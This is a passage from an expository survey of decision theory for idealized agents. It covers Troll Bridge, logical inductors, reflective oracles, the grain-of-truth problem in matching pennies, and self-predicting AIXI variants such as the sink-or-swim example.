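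By contrast, a simple learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs may do well. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing, but if it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only when exploring, and the troll punishes it each time. Demski doesn't count this as a real case of Troll Bridge, because the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If the troll also punished any crossing that a record of safe crossings didn't justify, no agent could build up such a record, so failing to cross would not be a sign of bad reasoning.

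### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Some readers think the agent reasons well. One paraphrases its argument: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent and the bridge blows up. This reasoning is hard to fault for an agent that acts only on proofs. An outsider who knows the agent's program and sees it start to cross should expect an explosion.

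Demski replies with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by moving the queen into danger. The player decides against it, thinking that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. The player wrongly treats the move as evidence about how well they will play afterwards. In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded that expecting more bad moves after a bad-looking one can be sensible. The reasoning is circular only when the move looks bad *because* of the bad moves expected to follow it.

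Demski allows that the proof-based agent may be reasoning sensibly, since it has an independent reason to think it would cross only if something had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk, and the troll wouldn't punish it for that. It is certain that crossing would be a mistake only because of the proof.

Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion problem, which causal decision theorists use to argue against evidential decision theory. In the usual version of that problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistency would cause both the crossing and the explosion, so crossing is evidence of an explosion but doesn't cause it. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" and finds the set-up of the usual version unsatisfactory.

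Defenders of proof-based decision theory can also reply that the problem is unfair. Some of them hold that the agent can reasonably think its action controls whether PA is consistent, which would make its reason for not crossing a good one. Demski regards this as the crux. A commenter tried to show that any theory would fail against a suitable troll, one that blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. Demski answers that this setup assumes proofs are the right way to evaluate actions.

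The objection that the problem is unfair seems weaker against the probabilistic version. Its troll punishes only crossings caused by the chicken rule, so a program that crosses without checking P(cross) gets 10. This shows that crossing safely is possible, though not that the program would do well on other problems. The agent misses out on that 10 even if it initially thought the bridge was almost certainly safe.

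### Agents with limited time to think

No real agent knows everything that PA proves. One commenter objected that an agent might see that crossing has a higher expected payoff because it hasn't found the proof of X. The objection is right about the argument as stated, where □ means "PA proves". Letting □ mean "the agent's search finds a proof" answers the objection, but the argument then needs the variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

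This variant is due to Andrew Critch. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states it for sentences φ(k) that depend on a number k. Suppose PA proves, for all large enough k, that if φ(k) has a proof of length at most k, then φ(k) is true. Then PA proves φ(k) for all large enough k. Critch's derivation assumed that the system can check a proof using a second proof whose length is at most proportional to the first's. The 2026 paper shows that the theorem still holds if the second proof's length grows as a fixed power of the first's.

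According to *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, the length of the troublesome proof grows only logarithmically with the agent's search limit, so the proof fits within the limit when the limit is high enough. A particular search is still not guaranteed to find it.

Another commenter suggested that the agent should reflect that it is generally reasonable, decide to cross, and stop thinking. Demski replied that this requires a rule for when to stop. The proof is so short that the agent may have found it before it considers stopping. If the agent always stops early, it relies on beliefs that haven't had time to become reliable. It also can't go back to an earlier state of belief, because it would find the same proof again unless something had changed.

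A reader of *Pitfalls with Proofs* asked whether the problem disappears if the agent obeys its proofs only 99.9% of the time. That depends on how the troll responds the other 0.1% of the time. If the troll lets the agent cross safely when it disobeys a proof, a proof of X no longer guarantees that crossing yields −10, and step 6 fails. If the troll treats disobedience like exploration, the argument still works.

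### An inductor that can cross

In *Passing Troll Bridge*, Alexander Appel blocks the argument by limiting how much a new proof can change an agent's beliefs. The agent gets 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 if the bridge blows up. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by exploring.

In a standard logical inductor, a trader can't lose money by betting on a sentence that has been proved, so the rule that keeps traders within their budgets doesn't limit such bets. If a proof of X appeared, some trader could outweigh all the others by buying shares in X, limited only by the largest number it could name. The agent would come to believe X and would not cross except when exploring. A proof of X would therefore make X true, which is what Löb's theorem needs. Appel thinks this can make a standard inductor fail at Troll Bridge.

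The same loophole undermines Garrabrant's example of the rich trader that stops an agent from taking a $10 bill. Once there is a proof that the $10 bill pays $10, another trader can bet enough on it to overwhelm the rich one. Appel suspects that any inductor could end up taking either bill, depending on the order in which proofs appear.

Appel's variant limits each trade to what the trader could afford in the worst case. It also adds a trader called the enforcer, which starts with a large budget. The enforcer buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price, conditional on the agent crossing, drops below 51 cents. It buys more as the price falls, and at 50.5 cents it spends everything it has. As long as other traders don't outspend it, the estimated value of crossing stays above 0.505. The estimated value of staying eventually remains below 0.505, so the agent crosses.

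The enforcer should also make money. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those. About 199 out of every 200 crossings are then safe, so a share bought for 51 cents pays about 99.5 cents on average. Traders who bet against the enforcer lose money, and because their trades are limited too, they can't use a proof to make one enormous bet. An agent with this inductor would disbelieve a proof of X if it saw one. A proof of X would therefore no longer make X true, so the argument that such a proof exists fails.

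Appel's result has two gaps. He assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings, which is true if the agent sees each payoff immediately. He also relies on an unproved claim, similar to a known result about gamblers going broke, that a trader making losing bets is very unlikely ever to catch up with a much richer opponent.

The variant isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it by making rapidly growing bets on sentences that are already settled. But Appel finds that every theorem in the original paper on logical induction still holds for it. He calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects the right one not to need exploration.

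In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski objects that letting an agent's beliefs depart from proofs in this way is unprincipled. A trader can make a risk-free profit by betting on proved sentences whose prices lag behind, which is a good reason to bring prices into line with proofs faster. Doing so improves the agent's beliefs but leads to a much worse decision at the bridge.

### Bets on what would have happened

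Demski has a related argument that what an agent thinks *would* happen if it took an action should match what it expects *given that* it takes the action. Otherwise, a bookmaker can make money from the agent.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.2 to taking action *a*. Its counterfactual reasoning gives *a* an expected payoff of $10, but its expected payoff conditional on *a* is $4. Before it decides, a bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays $10 minus the actual payoff if the agent takes *a*, and is void otherwise. The agent values the ticket at 0.2 × (10 − 4) = $1.20 and buys it for $1. When the time comes to decide, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 50 cents. The agent now evaluates its options counterfactually. If it took *a*, it would expect a payoff of $10, so the ticket would be worth nothing. If it did anything else, the ticket would be void. Since the ticket seems worthless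 under every option, the agent sells it and loses 50 cents overall. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that the agent doesn't.

The argument applies only to actions with positive probability, and the loss shrinks as the action becomes less likely. An agent that is certain of its choice can therefore keep unusual beliefs about the alternatives, though Demski thinks real agents are seldom certain. The argument also assumes that buying the ticket doesn't affect the later choice. If *a* has positive probability only because the agent sometimes explores, the bookmaker may not profit, because the ticket then pays only when exploration overrides the agent's choice, and the agent may not have agreed to sell it in that case. Demski replies that causal decision theory would still advise such an agent to accept the losing trades.

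Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a similar case against causal decision theory. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a version with two boxes. A predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to take and $3 in the other, and the agent may decline to play. If the agent assigns probability p to the predictor expecting it to take the first box, it calculates an expected value of 3 − 4p dollars for that box and 4p − 1 for the second. These values add up to $2, so the better box always seems to be worth at least $1. The agent therefore plays and, if the predictor is never wrong, loses $1 every time.

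In Troll Bridge, an agent that calculates counterfactual expectations by conditioning, as evidential decision theory does, refuses to cross for what looks like a bad reason. Conditioning seems natural if counterfactual expectations have to equal conditional ones, but any method that treats an action like new information is likely to have this problem. This is because an agent that has proved "if I cross, the bridge blows up" and then adds "I cross" must conclude that the bridge blows up.

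Demski avoids this by requiring the two expectations to be equal in fact, without calculating one from the other. Suppose an agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and it chooses by the counterfactual one. If PA proved X, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. It would then cross because crossing looked good, the troll would do nothing, and the agent would get 10. So a proof of X wouldn't make X true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without a proof of X, the conditional expectation also stays at 10. The two expectations would differ only if PA proved X, which never happens, so a bookmaker can't exploit the difference.

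A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski considers this an impossible problem rather than a test of reasoning, because the troll punishes every agent that doesn't decide by conditioning, and agents that do decide by conditioning don't cross anyway.

When he proposed this, Demski hadn't yet found a concrete method for producing such expectations. Fixing the value of crossing at 10 wouldn't work, because an agent should be able to learn that a bridge is dangerous. But if counterfactual expectations are too independent of conditional ones, experience may never make them agree. For example, in a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and prizes of $1 and $10, an agent that reasons causally takes one box as an experiment and gets $10. It then concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both, and nothing it observes can correct this,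 because it never sees the payoff of the choice it didn't make. Demski suggests using bets that are refunded if the agent doesn't take a given action, so that traders can't profit from false beliefs about actions not taken. Ordinary conditional bets already work this way, but proofs such as X also affect their prices, and he was looking for a kind of bet without that problem.

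## Matching pennies between two universal predictors

The predictors in Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus were reliable by assumption. In matching pennies, two agents have to predict each other. Both show heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each knows the other's source code. If each could predict the other's move, the first player would match it and the second would play the opposite, so their moves would have to be both the same and different. If each instead tries to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end, so neither ever moves.

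More computing power doesn't help if both players have it. A player with a halting oracle, which determines whether an ordinary program ever stops, can predict any ordinary program but can't in general predict another player with a halting oracle.

### The grain-of-truth problem

The players could also learn about each other by playing repeatedly. Each starts with a list of policies the opponent might be following, gives each policy a positive probability, and updates on what it sees. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the game and always play a best response to their beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy, if each player's list contains the opponent's actual policy. They called this condition a grain of truth.

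This condition is hard to meet. A designer might give each player a list of every computable policy, so that each learns to predict any computable opponent. Suppose the first player were itself a deterministic program. The second player could then run that program in each round and show the other side of the coin. This policy would be computable, so it would be on the first player's list, and the first player should learn to predict it and start winning. But the first player would lose every round. It therefore can't be computable, so it isn't on the second player's list. The same argument applies with the roles reversed, so neither player is on the other's list.

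Adding the missing policy to the list doesn't solve the problem. The Future of Humanity Institute explained that the best policy against a player with the longer list is usually another policy that isn't on the list. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses of players who consider exactly the policies in that class.

Small classes with this property are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. One policy has no fixed round and defects only after the opponent does. Whatever probabilities a player gives these policies, its best response is in the class. If the class also includes tit for tat, which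 cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction on which AIXI is based, has the same difficulty. It combines the forecasts of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight, but no program can compute the combined forecast exactly. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that this remains true if every program can consult the same deterministic oracle. A stronger oracle makes the forecast computable, but it also adds new hypotheses, and the best predictor for the larger class again can't be computed, even with that oracle. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes it as a fundamental flaw that these ideal agents can't consider environments containing equally powerful agents.

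### An oracle that may answer at random

The obstruction applies to deterministic oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. For a program that always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle says yes.
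- If the probability is below p, the oracle says no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may say either, and may choose at random.

The oracle randomizes afresh each time, even if it has answered the same question before. The contrary program from the diagonal argument can now consult the oracle about itself:

```
L:  ask whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2
    if the answer is yes, output 0
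    if the answer is no, output 1
```

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes. L then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so a would be 1 and L would never output 1. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, so a would be 0 and L would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − a must be exactly 1/2. The oracle must therefore answer yes or no at random with equal probability, which is allowed because the probability that L outputs 1 is exactly p.

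If L queries the oracle about 0.8 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives 1 − a = 0.8, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.2 and L outputs 1 with probability 0.8. A logical inductor's price for a sentence about its own price settles in the same way, but the oracle needs no learning process.

A program can use the oracle to find another program's probability as precisely as needed. If the probability is 0.3, the oracle answers no when asked whether it exceeds 1/2, yes for 1/4, no for 3/8 and no for 5/16, so the probability is between 0.25 and 0.3125. Further questions keep halving the interval, but no finite number of them shows that the probability is exactly 0.3. Programs like L could cause a contradiction only by behaving differently at exactly 1/2 than at values just beside it, and this imprecision prevents that.

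Some programs may never halt. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer every question about M as if M output 1 with a single probability q between 0.3 and 0.5. Any q in that range is allowed, as long as the oracle's answers about all other programs are consistent with it.

### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can answer every question about every program consistently. Ruling out a contradiction for L doesn't establish this. They describe a candidate oracle by two infinite tables, one giving the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question and the other giving the probability that each program outputs 1.

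They then define which pairs of tables may follow a given pair. In the new table of answers, the entry for M and p is 1 if M's probability in the old table of outputs is above p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it equals p. The new table of outputs comes from following each program for one step. If the program tosses a coin, for example, its new entry is the average of the old entries for the two states it might reach. If it consults the oracle, the weights for this average come from the old table of answers.

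A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own permitted successors. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that every pair has at least one permitted successor, that any mixture of two permitted successors of a pair is also a permitted successor, and that whenever a sequence of permitted steps converges, its limit is also a permitted step.

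The program L shows why the oracle must be free to randomize. If a is below 1/2, its next value must be 1, and if a is above 1/2, its next value must be 0, so the graph of the next value against a drops from 1 to 0 at a = 1/2. A fixed point is where this graph crosses the diagonal, the line on which the two values are equal. If the oracle had to answer a definite yes or no at 1/2, the diagonal would pass through the gap in the graph, and there would be no fixed point. Because the oracle may randomize there, the next value can be anything from 0 to 1, so a vertical line fills the gap and crosses the diagonal at 1/2.

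### How two players with the same oracle play

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose the better of two actions, 0 and 1. Write U(0) and U(1) for their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues have the agent ask about a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. It consults the oracle once, so it always reaches a decision, even if E refers to other agents that are asking the oracle about this one.

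In matching pennies, let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads, and let heads be action 1. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. For the first player, heads is worth y and tails 1 − y, so its program E outputs 1 with probability

(y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y.

For the second player, heads is worth 1 − x and tails x, and the same formula gives 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle's answer would have to make the first player show heads, so x would be 1. But then the second player would show tails, and y would be 0. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0 and y would be 1. So y must be 1/2. x must also be 1/2, because otherwise the second player would strictly prefer one side and y would be 0 or 1.

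Both players therefore show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, since each program only queries which action is better and has no instruction to randomize. In Death in Damascus, an agent whose options were tied had no reason to choose between them with any particular odds. Here the oracle breaks the tie, and its answers are consistent only if it does so with equal odds.

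Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in a game with any number of players, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. They also show that for a limited set of questions, one can find suitable answers by constructing a game and solving for its equilibria.

An equilibrium can be bad for the players. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so two such agents defect even if they run identical code. Two copies of Slepnev's proof-based agent cooperate in the same game. The difference comes from how the agents evaluate actions. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory and give each agent a program that models its world and takes its action as input. This program is a first-person hypothesis, and the oracle doesn't help anyone find it.

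### Learning against an equal

These players know each other's programs, but to solve the grain-of-truth problem, Leike and colleagues consider players that have to learn. Their class contains every environment that a coin-tossing program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can generate. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that may not halt, so each program yields a proper probability distribution.

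An agent that considers this whole class can use the oracle to combine the hypotheses into one forecast, which also belongs to the class. It can then estimate the value of each action and ask the oracle which value is higher, so its best policy is computable with the oracle. An environment that contains several such agents is therefore in the class, and each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

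#### How hard the oracle is to compute

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit-computable: a program can keep producing guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. At stage k, the program proposes answers to the first k questions in a list of all questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It then runs the programs those questions are about for k steps to check whether their outputs so far contradict the proposed answers. If they don't, it moves to the next stage, and if every way of continuing fails, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. The program changes each choice only finitely often, because each stage has finitely many proposals and the existence proof guarantees that some series of choices never fails.

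By contrast, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that AIXI itself isn't limit-computable.

It follows that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles. Suppose some program could use any reflective oracle to decide whether other programs halt. That program could then calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer to a question about itself, instead of asking for it, and output the opposite. The calculation involves no coin tosses, so the program's output would be certain. The oracle's answer would then also have to be certain, and the program would contradict it.

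#### When the players know the game

Leike and colleagues also stated, without proof, that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to their agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor from the 2016 paper, prove this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The proof covers any computable game that the players know and repeat forever, and the paper drops the earlier claim that players must know their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

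This is surprising, because a player that maximizes expected utility never needs to randomize. If an opponent usually plays rock, for example, the best response is to play paper every time. Earlier impossibility results relied on similar reasoning. John Nachbar proved that a class of policies can't meet several natural conditions at once. One of them is that for every randomizing policy, the class contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomizing policy chooses with more than some fixed probability. The class of Leike and colleagues escapes the impossibility result by violating this condition. It contains a policy based on Cantor's construction, which in round t uses the oracle to find what the t-th program on the list would do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on the list, so this policy is certain to differ from each of them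 in at least one round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young also objected that a rational player randomizes only if its options are exactly tied. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties almost never occur, and the players fail to reach an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. They add that the oracle, by filling in the probabilities of programs that don't halt, can adjust a player's beliefs enough to make its options exactly tied. This answers the objection, but it means the players' even odds depend on the oracle as well as on what they observe.

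#### When the players don't know the game

If the players also have to learn the rules, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which neither player knows that it is playing matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three, although it could win every round by always showing heads. The second could also win every round, by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each player starts out strongly believing that any departure from its pattern would bring a reward of 0 forever. It gives the true situation some probability, but not enough to justify the risk. The belief survives because the player never tests it, just as the rich trader's bets on the $10 bill are never tested.

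Leike and colleagues replace the best response with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. It therefore tries actions that are not optimal under its overall beliefs. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, even one the players don't know, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of the best response tends to 1, for every positive ε. The policies are limit-computable, and the players need not know at first that they have opponents.

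The guarantee has two weaknesses. The players may still respond badly in situations that never come up, since they have no chance to learn about them. An agent that has fallen into an irreversible trap while exploring can also meet the standard, because the standard compares it only with the best it can still do.

The 2025 paper also extends reflective oracles from yes-or-no outputs to larger sets of actions and observations. Wyeth describes it in *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* as basically a journal version of the 2016 paper. Apart from the theorem about known games, the 2025 paper mostly makes the earlier definitions and algorithms explicit.

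### Predicting part of a sequence

A predictor can benefit from being among its own hypotheses even if it has no opponent. Suppose every second bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, and the other bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern. In their example, the predictor's own forecasts determine the other bits, and the predictor keeps becoming uncertain about the copied ones.

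Kusum proves that a version of Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle always learns such patterns. The proof uses the hypothesis "every second bit repeats the one before, and the predictor's own forecast is right for the other bits". This hypothesis is available to the predictor because its forecasts are computable with the oracle. The hypothesis and the predictor do equally well on the other bits, so the predictor can do worse than the hypothesis only on the repeated bits.

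How far the predictor can fall behind in total depends on the length of the hypothesis. If the hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor can assign probability 1/2 to the correct repeated bit at most 20 times. A rescaled version of ordinary Solomonoff induction also learns definite rules like this one. Kusum's theorem covers both definite rules and rules that give only a range for the probability of the next bit.

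### Which oracle the players share

All these results depend on the players consulting the same oracle, and there are many reflective oracles. For example, if the program L is changed to output 1 when the oracle returns yes and 0 when it returns no, an oracle that always returns yes is correct, because L then always outputs 1. An oracle that always returns no is also correct, and so is one that answers by tossing a fair coin.

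The same ambiguity affects games. Suppose two players each win a dollar if their coins match and nothing if they differ. One reflective oracle makes both show heads every time, another makes both show tails, and a third makes each show heads half the time, so they win only half the rounds. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational-number payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. The theory therefore predicts that the players will reach an equilibrium, but which one depends on the oracle.

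If the players have different oracles, they may not reach one at all. In the same game, if one player's oracle favours heads and the other's favours tails, each player would expect to match the other, and both would get nothing.

The choice of oracle also affects what the players can compute. If a program never halts, an oracle may assign any probability to the program's output. Wyeth and colleagues use this freedom to show that some reflective oracle makes any given probability distribution over sequences computable. Most such distributions aren't limit-computable, so some reflective oracles aren't either.

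Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that real players share an oracle. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Real players also have limited computing power, and the program that approximates an oracle doesn't indicate when its answers are reliable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both the world and itself, and the shared-oracle assumption is more natural in that case.

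## Sink or swim and agents that predict their own later actions

The players in matching pennies use a reflective oracle to predict each other, and an agent can also use one to predict itself. The agent learns one probability distribution over its whole history of actions and observations. To act, it conditions on each available action and takes the one with the best forecast. That forecast includes the agent's later actions, because the agent doesn't assume that it controls them.

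Write h for the history so far, a for a possible present action, r₀ for the reward now, r₁ for the next one and so on. Let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent takes the action a with the highest

Q(h, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | h, a].

AIXI maximizes a similar sum but assumes that it will take the best available action at each later step. Here the expectation averages over the agent's possible later actions, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are, just as it does for external events such as the weather.

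### Choosing one action at a time

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues described an agent of this kind, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. They wanted a theory for programs such as MuZero, which search ahead for good moves and train a network to predict what the search will find. Self-AIXI keeps one list of hypotheses about its environment, which it updates on its observations, and another about its own policy, which it updates on its actions.

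Suppose Self-AIXI starts out expecting its later actions to be nearly random. The action that looks best on this assumption is usually better than a random one, so the agent acts better than it predicted. It learns from its past actions to expect better ones in future, and takes this into account when choosing its next action. Its behaviour can keep improving even though it plans only one step ahead. In experiments with small approximations of both agents, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

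*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines the two lists, actions and observations, into one sequence. Its self-reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle to apply Solomonoff induction to this sequence, so an action can be evidence about the environment. In a game against a copy of itself, for example, the agent's own move is evidence about the copy's move.

### The agent on the island

Wyeth credits the example called Sink or swim to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach the next one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Let staying be worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, and let s be the probability the agent gives to swimming once it has jumped. Leaving out discounting,

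Q(stay) = 0.5 and Q(jump) = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s.

The agent jumps only if s is above 0.5, so at s = 0.3 it stays. Yet if it were in the water, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0. The correct value of s is therefore 1.

The agent never finds this out. Suppose its doubt comes from two hypotheses about its own policy. Under both, it stays on the island, but under one it would swim if it were in the water, and under the other it would sink. Both predict its actual behaviour equally well, so their probabilities remain 0.3 and 0.7 however long it stays. The rich trader kept its belief about the $10 bill for the same reason, but this agent's false belief is about itself.

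Small doubts can cause this. If the crossing takes ten strokes and the agent is 90% sure of making each one, s is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's list of policies contains the policy it follows. They left finding such a list to future work, and Wyeth and colleagues later used a reflective oracle to supply one.

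The other assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall is the best achievable value minus the value of its predicted behaviour. Roughly, the shortfall after the worst possible next action must be, on average, less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent is likely to take. In Sink or swim the shortfall is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the island and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in the water, which is 1.4 times as large. With γ = 0.9 the limit is about 1.11, so the assumption fails. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that making this assumption is essentially assuming the conclusion, since in this example it amounts to already knowing that the agent would swim.

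### Planning the whole sequence

AIXI has no trouble with Sink or swim. It plans to jump and then swim, values this plan at 1 and carries it out. But an agent that plans all its later actions can't represent the possibility that something will interfere with them.

Wyeth illustrates this with an example suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, planning each time to behave properly, because it chooses its later actions and never predicts them. Wyeth borrows a phrase from the debate about Levi's view to say that for AIXI "deliberation crowds out prediction".

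If the room has the same payoffs as the island, staying out is worth 0.5, going in and behaving properly is worth 1, and going in and misbehaving is worth 0. If radiation makes the robot misbehave 70% of the time, a robot that plans its whole sequence of actions values going in at 1, so it goes in and gets 0.3 on average. A robot that has learned to predict itself assigns the correct probability of 0.3 to behaving properly, so it stays out and gets 0.5. The swimmer makes the same calculation, but its 0.3 is wrong. An agent that has never been in the water or the room may have no way to tell whether its own estimate is correct.

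Meulemans and colleagues define intermediate agents, which plan their next k actions and predict the rest. In the crossing with ten strokes, an agent with k = 5 plans the jump and four strokes. It expects to complete the other six with probability 0.9⁶, or 0.53, so it jumps. An agent with k = 4 has to predict seven strokes, which lowers the probability to 0.48, so it doesn't jump. A larger k helps the swimmer, but it also means that the robot assumes more of its later actions instead of predicting them.

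If every action always has some fixed minimum chance of happening, self-reflective AIXI's estimates converge to the true values, which include the effects of interference. Wyeth's argument for this requires the environment, the agent's policy and the interference to all be computable with the oracle. Wyeth also acknowledges that the minimum chance indirectly introduces exploration.

Self-reflective AIXI is worse at correcting for faulty wiring than "hardened AIXI", an earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter. Suppose the wiring always swaps two actions. Hardened AIXI recalculates at each step what its program really chose, so it can learn to choose one action in order to get the other. Self-reflective AIXI chooses the action it wants, and the wiring swaps it for the other. Wyeth considers this fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should tell us which action we want to take if we have control.

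### Why the agent needs an oracle

An agent without a reflective oracle can fail to learn about its environment because it also predicts its own actions. An adversary could exploit this to defeat joint AIXI, the agent that Wyeth and Hutter studied in an environment whose rewards copy its last action. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given, so the probability it assigns to the correct sequence of rewards never falls below some fixed positive value, however long the sequence gets. For joint AIXI, the adversary can make this probability shrink to zero.

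The agent weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicts both the actions and the rewards. One hypothesis is that the actions are coin tosses and each reward equals the action before it. This hypothesis is right about the rewards, but it competes with others that predict the actions better and the rewards worse. The adversary can choose actions that let those other hypotheses keep significant weight.

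Rescaling the probabilities is enough to restore learning here, so the probability missing from the correct reward must go to hypotheses whose programs stop without producing another reward, rather than to the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter think rescaling is unlikely to work in environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

They also describe an agent that splits each hypothesis into a part about actions and a part about observations, and updates its weights only on the second part. Its forecasts never fall more than a constant factor behind AIXI's, so it learns the copying environment whatever the actions are. But its actions no longer change how much weight it gives each hypothesis.

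The basic difficulty is that none of the agent's hypotheses can describe the agent itself. A reflective oracle gives the agent a grain of truth about its own actions, as it did about opponents in matching pennies, so the agent's forecasts converge. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embedded agency. The approach's main limitation is that the agent has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own reasoning.

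### Can the agent trust itself?

The forecasts converge only for actions the agent takes, so an oracle doesn't make the swimmer jump in. Wyeth proposed a theorem that would give the swimmer a reason to jump. In the theorem, the environment is deterministic, and the agent gives probability at least 1 − δ to a hypothesis that describes the environment correctly and has the agent go on choosing by its usual formula. The conclusion is that for small enough δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible. The agent would only have to assume that it will probably go on choosing in the same way, not that it controls its later actions.

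Wyeth has since marked the theorem as "currently broken". The proof requires that the agent not undervalue any action by much, but the agent may badly undervalue actions it doesn't take. Wyeth suggests that specially chosen "cooperative" oracles might allow a repair, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The notice was still there in May 2026, and no repair seems to have appeared.

In Sink or swim, suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that it follows its formula, which has it stay on the island but swim if it is ever in the water. It assigns the other 1% to the hypothesis that it jumps and then sinks. When it considers jumping, it conditions on the jump, which rules out the first hypothesis and leaves only the second. So s = 0, jumping looks worthless, and the agent stays, just as the first hypothesis predicts. It gets 0.5 when it could have had 1 by jumping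 and swimming. Lowering the 1% to one in a billion doesn't change the result.

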